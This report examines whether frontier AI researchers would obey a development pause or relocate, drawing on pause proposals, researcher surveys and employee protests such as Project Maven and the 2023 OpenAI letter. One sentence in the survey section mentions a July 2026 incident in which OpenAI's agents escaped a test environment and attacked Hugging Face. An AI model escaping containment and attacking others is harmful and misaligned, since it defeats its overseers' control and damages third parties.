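# Whether AI Researchers Would Comply with a Development Pause or Move Abroad

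## What a pause would ask of researchers and how they could respond

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Some researchers and company heads now want that work to slow down or stop until developers can do it safely. A pause is a halt or deliberate slowing of frontier development, either ordered by a government or agreed among developers.

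Many plans for a pause concentrate on computing power, as Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, observes in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. Chips come from a narrow supply chain and inspectors can count them, but it is harder to keep people from moving. If a government stopped frontier development, its researchers could stop too or continue in another country, and the more who continued, the less the pause would slow AI. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that a six-month American moratorium would have no force abroad, where governments and companies would keep building. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch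 up in about six months. Researchers who moved and took their knowledge with them could shorten that time. As Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), they might also be the ones least worried about safety.

Nobody appears to have asked frontier researchers directly how they would respond to a pause. The evidence is indirect, and how far it applies depends on the kind of pause and whose behaviour one is trying to predict.

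### Kinds of pause

A company pause binds only the firm's own staff, who receive it as an instruction from management. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic began one in November 2026 by delaying the first training stage of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. A pause may stop one training run but allow smaller experiments, or it may only withhold a tool. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026) describes a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model in research on improving later ones. Employees who dislike the instruction can resign and join a competitor in the same city rather than move abroad.

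Several companies can also agree to pause together. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes one such scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to create biological weapons. When a model fails these tests, its developer pauses and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. The первый developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold.

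During the pause, nobody would train, fine-tune or deploy the failed model or similar ones, companies would restrict access to similar models already on the market, and nobody would publish related research. Alaga and Schuett are less certain that researchers should have to stop doing that research. If they don't have to, a researcher could keep developing the same idea in private. Some staff would also have to investigate why the model failed and make it safer, so many people would keep working during the pause but on different tasks.

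The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in how they are enforced: by public opinion, the other signatories to a contract, a shared auditor, or a regulator with legal powers. Under the contract, a company could still choose to pay the penalty instead of pausing. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to slow down together may look like a cartel. UA.News reports in the Chinese edition of its article that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

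Researchers could not avoid a national pause by changing employers, but they could still do the same work legally abroad. No government had ordered such a pause by late 2026. In July of that year, researchers at the large labs signed a letter saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asking Washington to support an international effort to build them (quoted in Fortune, 2026). What a national pause would forbid depends on how legislators wrote it. The essay *We're not ready* warns of two partial versions. In one, only some countries pause, and many researchers move elsewhere. In the other, the law bans large training runs but not improvements to algorithms, so a researcher could obey it and still make the next generation of systems more capable. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation and thinks the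 international questions are harder. If he is right, a national pause is more achievable than an international one, but researchers could avoid it by moving abroad.

The full version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a detailed draft treaty for an international pause. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to prevent superintelligence for now. The treaty would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. New training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

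The draft treaty would also restrict research on methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks would stay legal. States could not assist prohibited research, including by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it, so the rule could apply to university seminars as well as labs. A domestic agency would set penalties, and inspectors could interview people who used to do the prohibited research and track where they work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds that companies such as OpenAI could continue serving their existing models, which would preserve a fair number of engineering jobs.

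Even this treaty would leave gaps if few countries joined. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement between the United States and China alone, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

### What a researcher could do

Faced with any of these, a researcher has at least six courses open:

- Stopping. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* suggests that labs offer capabilities staff, the people who work on making systems more capable, several years of paid leave. An engineer who accepted would have stopped.
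- Moving to permitted or safety work. During its delay Anthropic transferred dozens of capabilities engineers to teams for alignment, safety and monitoring, UA.News reports, and more than 100 others were to follow.
- Leaving the field, as an engineer would who gave up running training clusters and took a job in a bank's software department.
- Working covertly, for instance by testing a forbidden training method on a few chips in a university basement.
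- Working remotely for a foreign lab. The draft treaty foresees a company in one jurisdiction that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.
- Emigrating, say from San Francisco to a lab in a country without a pause, where the forbidden work remains legal.

Secret research during a pause is practical up to a point. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes far more chips, which are easier to detect. A lone violator could keep coming up with ideas but would struggle to learn which ones worked at scale. Scher's list of likely violators also includes secret state projects, so a researcher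 might break a pause on the orders of a government that had signed it.

The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), asks whether a pause by the United States and China would mean revoking American AI researchers' passports to stop them from emigrating, a measure he associates with autocratic regimes. Any estimate of how many researchers would move abroad assumes that they would be free to leave and would find computing power at their destination.

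Researchers would have options besides complying or leaving. Some might keep working covertly or work remotely for a lab abroad, and migration figures would miss both groups. Others might leave without defying the pause. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a forum proposal from May 2026, notes that researchers in the United States on H-1B work visas who lose their jobs have 60 days to find a new sponsor. A foreign engineer whose project closed might go home because she had obeyed the pause, and do no forbidden work there.

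Researchers' choices would also depend on how long the pause lasted. A six-week delay would give hardly anyone a reason to move abroad, but Scher and colleagues contemplate a halt that might last decades. Over a longer pause, the same person could take paid leave in the first year, try safety work in the second and accept a foreign offer in the third, so a count of who had complied would depend on when it was taken.

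A forecast of total research activity doesn't show what individual researchers would choose. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort going into frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. That effort would shrink if investors withdrew their money, even if many researchers were still willing to work. His guess could be right and a large minority of researchers could still be willing to leave if someone abroad paid for the chips.

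### Whose behaviour the evidence describes

Evidence about "AI researchers" comes from groups of very different sizes. Surveys often draw on people who publish at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main academic conferences on machine learning. The draft treaty's notes put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000 and the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000. The staff estimate combines the 2,708 contributors named in reports on six models with an allowance for companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, that do not publish such lists. The notes describe a much smaller group within that staff, probably in the hundreds, as critical to frontier development. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for a frontier model.

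A survey of conference authors may provide very little information about the other two groups. Even if all 5,000 lab employees attended the conferences, a random sample of 1,000 attendees would contain only about 70 of them and about two of Luan's 150. If 95 percent of attendees complied with a pause, the 3,500 who didn't would still far outnumber the 470 contributors listed in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5, though most of the 3,500 might never have worked on a large training run. If a dozen of Luan's 150 moved to a foreign lab together, the lab would gain 8 percent of the people he had in mind, and no survey of conference authors would detect it.

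Researchers' circumstances also differ. A doctoral student who trains small models might barely notice a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A lab engineer could lose her whole current job, and the leader of a training run is the person a foreign lab would most want to hire. A survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite provides weak evidence of such differences. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents from AI labs rated labs scrutinising one another at 1.2, compared with 0.3 for academics and 0.2 for people from civil society. These differences were not statistically significant, so they justify only caution about pooling the groups.

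These people may also become less important to foreign labs. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. The movement of chips and model weights would then matter more.

### What people say and what they do

Evidence about compliance can come from stated preferences, which are what people say they would do, or from observed behaviour, which is what they did when faced with a real choice. In the same 51-person survey, 93 percent thought that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is an opinion about companies, and it doesn't show whether the same respondents would turn down a foreign salary after their own projects closed. Even if they were asked directly, their answers would have no consequences for them. To discourage a pause, some might claim they would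 emigrate, while others might promise to comply because it sounds responsible. Observed behaviour avoids these problems, but the people observed were responding to a different rule, often in a different field.

The May 2026 proposal, which has not yet been carried out, would first survey lab researchers on when they would act on their concerns, then invite them to sign a conditional pledge. Each would step away from capabilities work for a fixed number of months if enough colleagues across the labs promised the same. Leave, a sabbatical or a switch to safety projects would all count. Signing would put the signatory's job at some risk, so a signature would be better evidence of commitment than a survey answer. However, it would measure willingness to join a temporary collective walk-out rather than to obey a law.

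Anyone who surveyed researchers about whether they would stop work would have to account for non-response bias, which arises when people who answer differ from people who do not. Let *r* be the share who respond, *p* the share of respondents who say they would stop, and *q* the share of non-respondents who would say so if asked. The true figure for the whole group is *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*. If 20 percent respond, and 60 percent of respondents and 30 percent of non-respondents are willing to stop, the true figure is 36 percent, but the survey result would be 60 percent. If nothing is known about the non-respondents, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 92 percent. A larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow that range.

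Lab staff have particular reasons to stay silent. The proposal acknowledges that answering could endanger a respondent's job, and anyone planning to work covertly would be unwise to say so in writing. Open letters are even harder to interpret, because organisers choose whom to approach. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the organisers of the July 2026 letter had concentrated on senior people, who signed at a much higher rate than the staff as a whole. An employee who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, feared for their job, or never received it.

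## What researchers say about risk and the pace of AI

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has conducted the longest-running surveys of AI researchers. It has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. In 2023 and 2024 it asked how fast they would like AI to progress, which is the closest these surveys come to asking about a pause. Both times, about a third of respondents preferred slower progress, and at least as many preferred faster progress.

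### The newest surveys

AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main results. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six venues, including NeurIPS and ICML. It received 2,052 replies (10 percent) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

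Asked about their preferred pace of AI progress over the next five years, 34 percent of respondents chose faster, 29 percent the current speed and 34 percent slower. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that the split was about 38, 27 and 35 percent in October 2023. The total for slower progress hardly changed, but support for "much slower" progress rose from 5 to 9 percent, so support for "somewhat slower" must have fallen from 30 to about 25 percent.

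Both surveys also asked how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2024 the average answer to the general version of this question was 18.3 percent. The median was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent in 2023. A small shift in answers was enough to double the median, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and the median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as slightly more than half of them choose 10 or above. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent in 2024, compared with about 47 percent in 2023, weighting each version by its number of answers.

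| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Prefer slower progress | 35% | 34% |
| of whom "much slower" | 5 points | 9 points |
| Prefer current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Prefer faster progress | about 38% | 34% |
| Median probability of extinction or similar (general question) | 5% | 10% |
| Gave at least 10% (all versions) | about 47% | 51% |
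| Want more priority for safety research | 70% | 72% |

The 2024 answers were 21 months old when they were published. They predate the events of 2026, including the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

In a more recent and much smaller poll, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that they had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. Preprints counted, so the criteria were looser than in the AI Impacts surveys. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that almost 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7 percent wanted a temporary suspension and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm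 over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), apparently based on the same poll, reports that more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

The 15.7 percent amounts to about 16 people. Even if Cybernews had drawn its sample at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 23 percent. The poll also took place about a month after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity within the decade, so researchers with strong feelings may have been more likely to take part. The poll therefore can't show that opinion has shifted since 2024, although such a shift would hardly be surprising. Its advantage is that respondents could choose a suspension as an answer.

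### What the speed question asked

AI Impacts did not offer that answer. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". They told respondents to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally" and offered five answers, from "much slower" to "much faster". AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from one survey to the next, so the same instruction presumably applied in 2024.

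The instruction makes the question easier to answer, but it also leaves out the main difficulty with a national pause. Suppose a researcher in San Francisco wants every lab in the world to slow down but thinks an American pause would just let Chinese companies take the lead. She could truthfully answer "somewhat slower" and then campaign against an American pause. If it became law anyway, she might even decide she could do more good at a lab abroad, which would also be consistent with her answer.

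The question also has no option for stopping. Anyone who wanted a worldwide halt to AI progress would presumably have picked "much slower", so at most about 9 percent of the 2024 respondents supported one. Support for a narrower pause could be higher, since someone who wanted to stop the largest training runs but speed up medical AI could not say so in their answer. Support also depends on the circumstances. Almost everyone in the 51-person survey that Alaga and Schuett cite favoured a pause once a lab had found dangerous capabilities, but many of them might be content with the current pace until then.

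"Current speed" may also have meant different things in the two years. Sixty percent of the 2023 respondents thought that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, while only 17 percent thought it had been faster in the first half. If progress continued to accelerate, a researcher who chose the current speed in 2024 was endorsing a faster pace than one who gave the same answer in 2023. Tolerance for speed could therefore have grown even if the percentages stayed stable. Answers could also have changed without a change in preference, because a researcher who wanted the 2023 pace back would have had to answer "slower" in 2024.

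Respondents were asked to imagine a world in which every project changed speed together, with no law, no penalties and no one left out. A researcher could want slower progress in that world and still object to every practical way of bringing it about. Press coverage has sometimes treated the answers as a vote on a pause. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* presented the 2023 figures as bearing on whether AI development needs a pause, and described the result as undecided.

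### Why worried researchers do not all want to slow down

Many researchers who see a serious risk of extinction from AI do not want its progress to slow. In 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something comparably bad, but only 34 percent preferred slower progress. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress was in the first group, about 17 percent of all respondents, or a third of those who saw this level of risk, did not want AI to slow down.

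That position may be coherent. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Somebody who expects AI to cure diseases may see every year of delay as harmful and accept a considerable risk to avoid it. Others may think a slower pace would not make AI any safer, because it would delay the dangerous step without changing it.

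Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found it contradictory that people could see a 10 percent chance of extinction and not report extreme concern. The same apparent contradiction appears in the 2024 results. Asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 83 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 46 percent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals, and 43 percent of AI that causes a catastrophe. The thirty-year limit may explain part of the gap, since the general extinction question has no time limit. But some respondents probably gave a probability without thinking through what it implied, and their answers would poorly predict what they would do when a pause threatened their jobs.

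Researchers agree much more about safety research than about the pace of AI progress. In 2023, 70 percent thought society should give safety research higher priority, as did 72 percent in 2024. In 2023, 35 percent wanted slower progress, so at least half of those who wanted more safety research did not want to slow down. Most researchers would give up nothing if safety research expanded, and it can expand at any pace of AI progress.

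This agreement also predates the recent alarm. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 (20 percent) took part. Sixty-eight percent said AI safety should be prioritised more than it was at the time, compared with 47 percent in a similar survey in 2016. Most of the increase had therefore happened three years before ChatGPT was released, and the figure has hardly changed since.

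The comparison is imperfect because the definitions of safety differ. Zhang and colleagues described it broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher with no interest in extinction risk could easily support that. AI Impacts defines safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising risk rather than improving capabilities, which is closer to the distinction a pause would make. The 2019 respondents were also less worried about catastrophe. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence was 2 percent, compared with 5 percent in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

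Researchers can want society to do more safety research without wanting to do it themselves. The AI Impacts survey summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems. A government trying to move capabilities researchers into safety work during a pause might find that many approved of the work but preferred to leave it to others.

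Researchers may also doubt the reasons for a pause. In a 2023 survey, 55 percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. If a government halted frontier development because voters were frightened, many researchers might conclude that it had acted out of ignorance. They could still obey, but they would have less reason to think they should.

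### Researchers inside the frontier labs

The people whose compliance would matter most are probably underrepresented in all these figures. According to Portfolio, the team that ran the 2024 survey thinks it includes too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find participants. An engineer who has spent three years on unpublished training runs would not have been invited.

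There is only weak evidence about how the few hundred people who lead frontier training runs differ from other AI researchers. In 2023, researchers in industry and in academia both gave median probabilities of at least 5 percent for extinction or something similar, and seniority had little effect on answers about extremely bad outcomes. But "industry" also includes people who build recommendation systems for shops, so we can infer little about those who lead frontier training runs from the similarity between industry and academia.

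Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed 22 interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has published 12. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the interviews. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented, so these estimates can't be generalised to all lab staff.

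Nanda and Jeffrey Ladish are both concerned about AI but drew opposite conclusions about where to work. Nanda said he would quit if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. If a pause permitted safety research, someone with Nanda's reasons could probably keep doing much the same job and would have little cause to move abroad. A colleague who was equally worried but trained larger models for a living would have to give up much more to comply.

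Irving also told Reuters that the labs exaggerate how much competition traps them and that they could stop on their own. This contradicts an assumption behind much of the debate, that a company that stops alone only falls behind. A survey question would not reveal this disagreement if respondents must assume that every project changes speed equally, because Irving and someone who would accept only a worldwide slowdown could both choose "much slower".

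### How far the survey results can be trusted

AI Impacts' survey response rates fell from 17 percent in 2022 to 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024, so critics can object that the people who reply are unusual. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly argued that many researchers are not very concerned about AI risk, and that these researchers may never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently from those who replied.

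Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts offered respondents about $50 each to give people without strong opinions a reason to take part. Around 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. If unconcerned researchers found the subject of extinction silly, more of them would probably have quit when they reached it.

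Her best evidence is that respondents to the AI Impacts survey who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5 percent chance of extinction or something comparable, the same as the whole group. Only about 10 percent of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs. A rush of responses from activists therefore can't explain the 5 percent median.

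This is a convincing defence of the risk figures, but it doesn't apply to the speed question. Someone may think extinction fairly likely and still refuse to answer because they expect campaigners to use the results. Grace mentions that in 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Twelve did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI. Twelve replies are too few to show how common this motive is. But researchers who decline for that reason probably oppose a slowdown, so their absence would make slower progress look more popular than it is.

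With a response rate of 10 percent, even a modest difference between respondents and non-respondents matters. If only 24 percent of non-respondents favoured slower progress, the 2024 figure would fall from 34 percent of respondents to 25 percent of everyone invited. Non-response could introduce an error far larger than the one-point difference between the 2023 figure of 35 percent and the 2024 figure, so the similar results are not evidence that opinion stayed the same.

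Grace accepts that AI Impacts could do more to estimate this bias, for example by paying some respondents much more than $50 and checking whether the answers changed. She also defends the response rate as normal for a survey of this size. Among other comparisons, she cites a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that was 53 percent larger but had a response rate of only 4 percent. This appears to be the survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio also mentions, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can believe that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and still answer an open question by writing about misinformation or jobs. The open question may even be better for predicting how researchers would respond to a pause, because it shows what is already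 on their minds.

The answers also depend heavily on how AI Impacts phrases its questions. The 2024 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042, but they put the same chance of automating every occupation at 2098. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. In 2023, respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence in 17 years when they were given a probability and asked for the year, and in 34 years when they were given a year and asked for the probability.

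The extinction questions have a similar oddity. In 2023, 47 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Of those AI Impacts asked about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI, 51 percent did. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but it suggests that respondents don't have exact probabilities in mind before they take the survey.

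In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI that were almost six orders of magnitude lower when they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning. AI researchers who write "5 percent" may also mean something far smaller. Grace doubts this, because someone who believed the risk was one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1, and many respondents gave figures well above 5 percent that are hard to read as tiny risks. She also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, when one would expect lower numbers if reflection reduced their estimates. Her arguments make such a large error unlikely, but a respondent who wrote 5 percent could still easily have written 2 or 15 on another day.

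AI Impacts usually checks for wording effects by asking the same question in several ways and comparing the results, but Grace and colleagues report only one wording of the speed question. Nobody knows how the answers would have changed if they had asked about "frontier development" instead of "global AI progress", or left out the instruction about all projects changing speed equally. The forecasts moved so much with phrasing that a swing of ten points in either direction would not be surprising here, and a swing that large would turn an even split into a clear lead for one side.

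The survey's funding has attracted suspicion too. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 round. Grace thinks the worry is reasonable in general, but says money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone. Much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. AI Impacts has published its questions and anonymised data, so critics can check for slanted wording.

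### From a preferred pace to obeying a law

Even an accurate answer to the speed question would not be enough to predict compliance. A respondent who wants slower progress worldwide may not want it in one country alone. Even if she does, she may prefer taxes, licences or voluntary agreements to a legal halt. And if she supports a legal halt, she may still take a job abroad when her own project closes, because she has a large mortgage or thinks the foreign lab needs careful people.

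People who oppose a pause may obey it for equally ordinary reasons. A researcher who answered "much faster" might dislike breaking the law, have children at school in California, or stand to lose access to the chips he needs for his work. In 2024, 34 percent preferred faster progress and 34 percent preferred slower progress, but neither figure is an estimate of how many would defy a pause or comply with one.

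Judging by the surveys, researchers would probably have been divided over a pause ordered in the political climate of late 2024. Even on the assumption that everyone in the world would slow down together, 63 percent of respondents preferred the current speed or a faster one. Support would probably have been lower for a national pause, which adds the fear of falling behind. The events of 2026 may have increased support for a pause, and the Cybernews poll hints that they did, but its sample of 103 people is too small to show by how much.

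A government could not count on persuading researchers to accept a pause just by telling them about the danger. Half of the 2024 respondents already put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more, and many of them wanted AI development to continue at the same speed or faster. To change their minds, the government would have to convince them that a pause would reduce the danger and that other countries would not continue without them.

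## Employee protests and refusals, from Project Maven to the 2026 slowdown letter

Researchers risk nothing by answering a survey, but some employees of AI companies have lost their jobs over protests. Employees have signed petitions, occupied offices and resigned to try to stop their employers from doing things they opposed. In the best-known case, Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after thousands of its staff objected, and other companies then did the work.

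### Project Maven

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence. That September, Google signed an 18-month contract to let the department use its AI tools to analyse drone footage. According to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), the deal was part of a push by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to sell to the government. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to conceal the contract by working through ECS Federal, a Virginia company. Google executives played it down as a $9 million deal, although they expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

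Gizmodo revealed Google's involvement in Project Maven in March 2018. By April, more than 3,000 employees had signed an internal petition (Fortune, 2018). They asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and to publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned. By June the petition had more than 4,000 signatures, according to ITPro Today's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash*. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly one in twenty had signed, and about one person resigned for every 330 signatures.

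On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract run out in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". A week later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. This fell short of what the petitioners had asked for, because Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

The Pentagon continued with Maven. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work and became the programme's main software supplier, and Amazon and Microsoft also worked on it. In 2024 Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, more than fifty times what Google's executives had said their contract was worth.

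Google removed its promise about weapons from its principles in February 2025. Two senior executives justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should win it. In 2026 Google followed OpenAI and xAI and agreed to let the US military use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, but Fortune (2026) reports that management did not change its position.

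The 2018 protesters got much of what they wanted from Google for almost seven years. Engineers who only wanted to avoid building weapons themselves could count that as a success, but it did very little to stop others from building them, because the Pentagon could hire Google's competitors. A pause faces the same problem when it stops only some of the companies or countries that can do the work.

### What researchers said they would refuse to do

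In 2019, a year after the protest, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* asked 524 conference authors about military work. Each respondent rated two of three applications, chosen at random, on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Lethal autonomous weapons scored −1.3 on average, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies −0.3 and military logistics 0.5. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 6 percent for logistics. Fifty-nine percent supported Google's decision to leave Maven, and 9 percent opposed it.

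Zhang and colleagues also asked survey respondents who opposed an application what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on it. Of those who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 75 percent said they would avoid the project themselves, 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1 percent said they would do nothing. Among everyone who answered about these weapons, including people who did not object to them, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 percent said they would speak out in the media or online.

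The survey's 31 percent is not directly comparable with the dozen resignations at Google, which were a far smaller share of staff. The survey combined resigning with threatening to resign, which is a much easier step. Maven analysed footage rather than choosing and firing at targets by itself, so fewer people may have objected to it as strongly. Most Google employees were not machine learning researchers, and Google gave way within three months of the first news report, before many employees had to decide whether to leave.

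Even so, the survey probably overstates how many would resign. Respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work at universities, and a university is unlikely to ask a professor to build an autonomous weapon, so a professor can promise to resign without expecting to have to. The 75 percent who said they would avoid the project may be a better guide, since a researcher at a large company can often turn down one project and keep her salary.

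Respondents' willingness to refuse also depended on what the work was for. Far more objected to weapons than to logistics, although both would have helped the same army. Most people who train frontier models chose that job, and many think it will do a great deal of good. A researcher who would resign rather than build a weapon might be just as determined to keep training models after a government told him to stop.

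### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and most of the board members who had removed him left.

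No other employee protest in AI has come close to the one at OpenAI in numbers or speed. The signatories were extremely hard to replace, and OpenAI would have had little left to run if nine in ten of its staff had gone. They also had less to lose than most protesters, because they could have expected a salary, plenty of chips and the same colleagues at Microsoft. Staff were due to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so many of them also had a financial reason to want Altman back and the company intact.

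The episode is about the closest thing there is to an observed case of frontier researchers relocating. Those with legal authority over the lab made a decision its staff disliked, and almost all the staff said they would continue the work elsewhere. They wanted to go on building the same systems under a leader they trusted, whereas the Maven protesters were defending a right to avoid work they thought wrong.

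Moving to Microsoft would still have been much easier than emigrating. Microsoft was an American company and a close partner, nobody had to break a law, and hardly anyone would have had to take their children out of school. The board gave way before anyone had to carry out the threat, so it remains a stated preference, although making it was riskier than answering a survey. Some employees may also have signed because everyone around them had.

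### Protests that failed

Google was much less accommodating in 2024. The dispute was over Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion for Google and Amazon to provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. On 16 April employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale. Google kept the contract. It dismissed about 28 people that week, and the protesters' campaign group puts the eventual total at about 50, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Google said everyone it dismissed had been directly involved in disrupting its offices, but some of them said they had never entered the protest areas. They filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes, but no outcome has become public.

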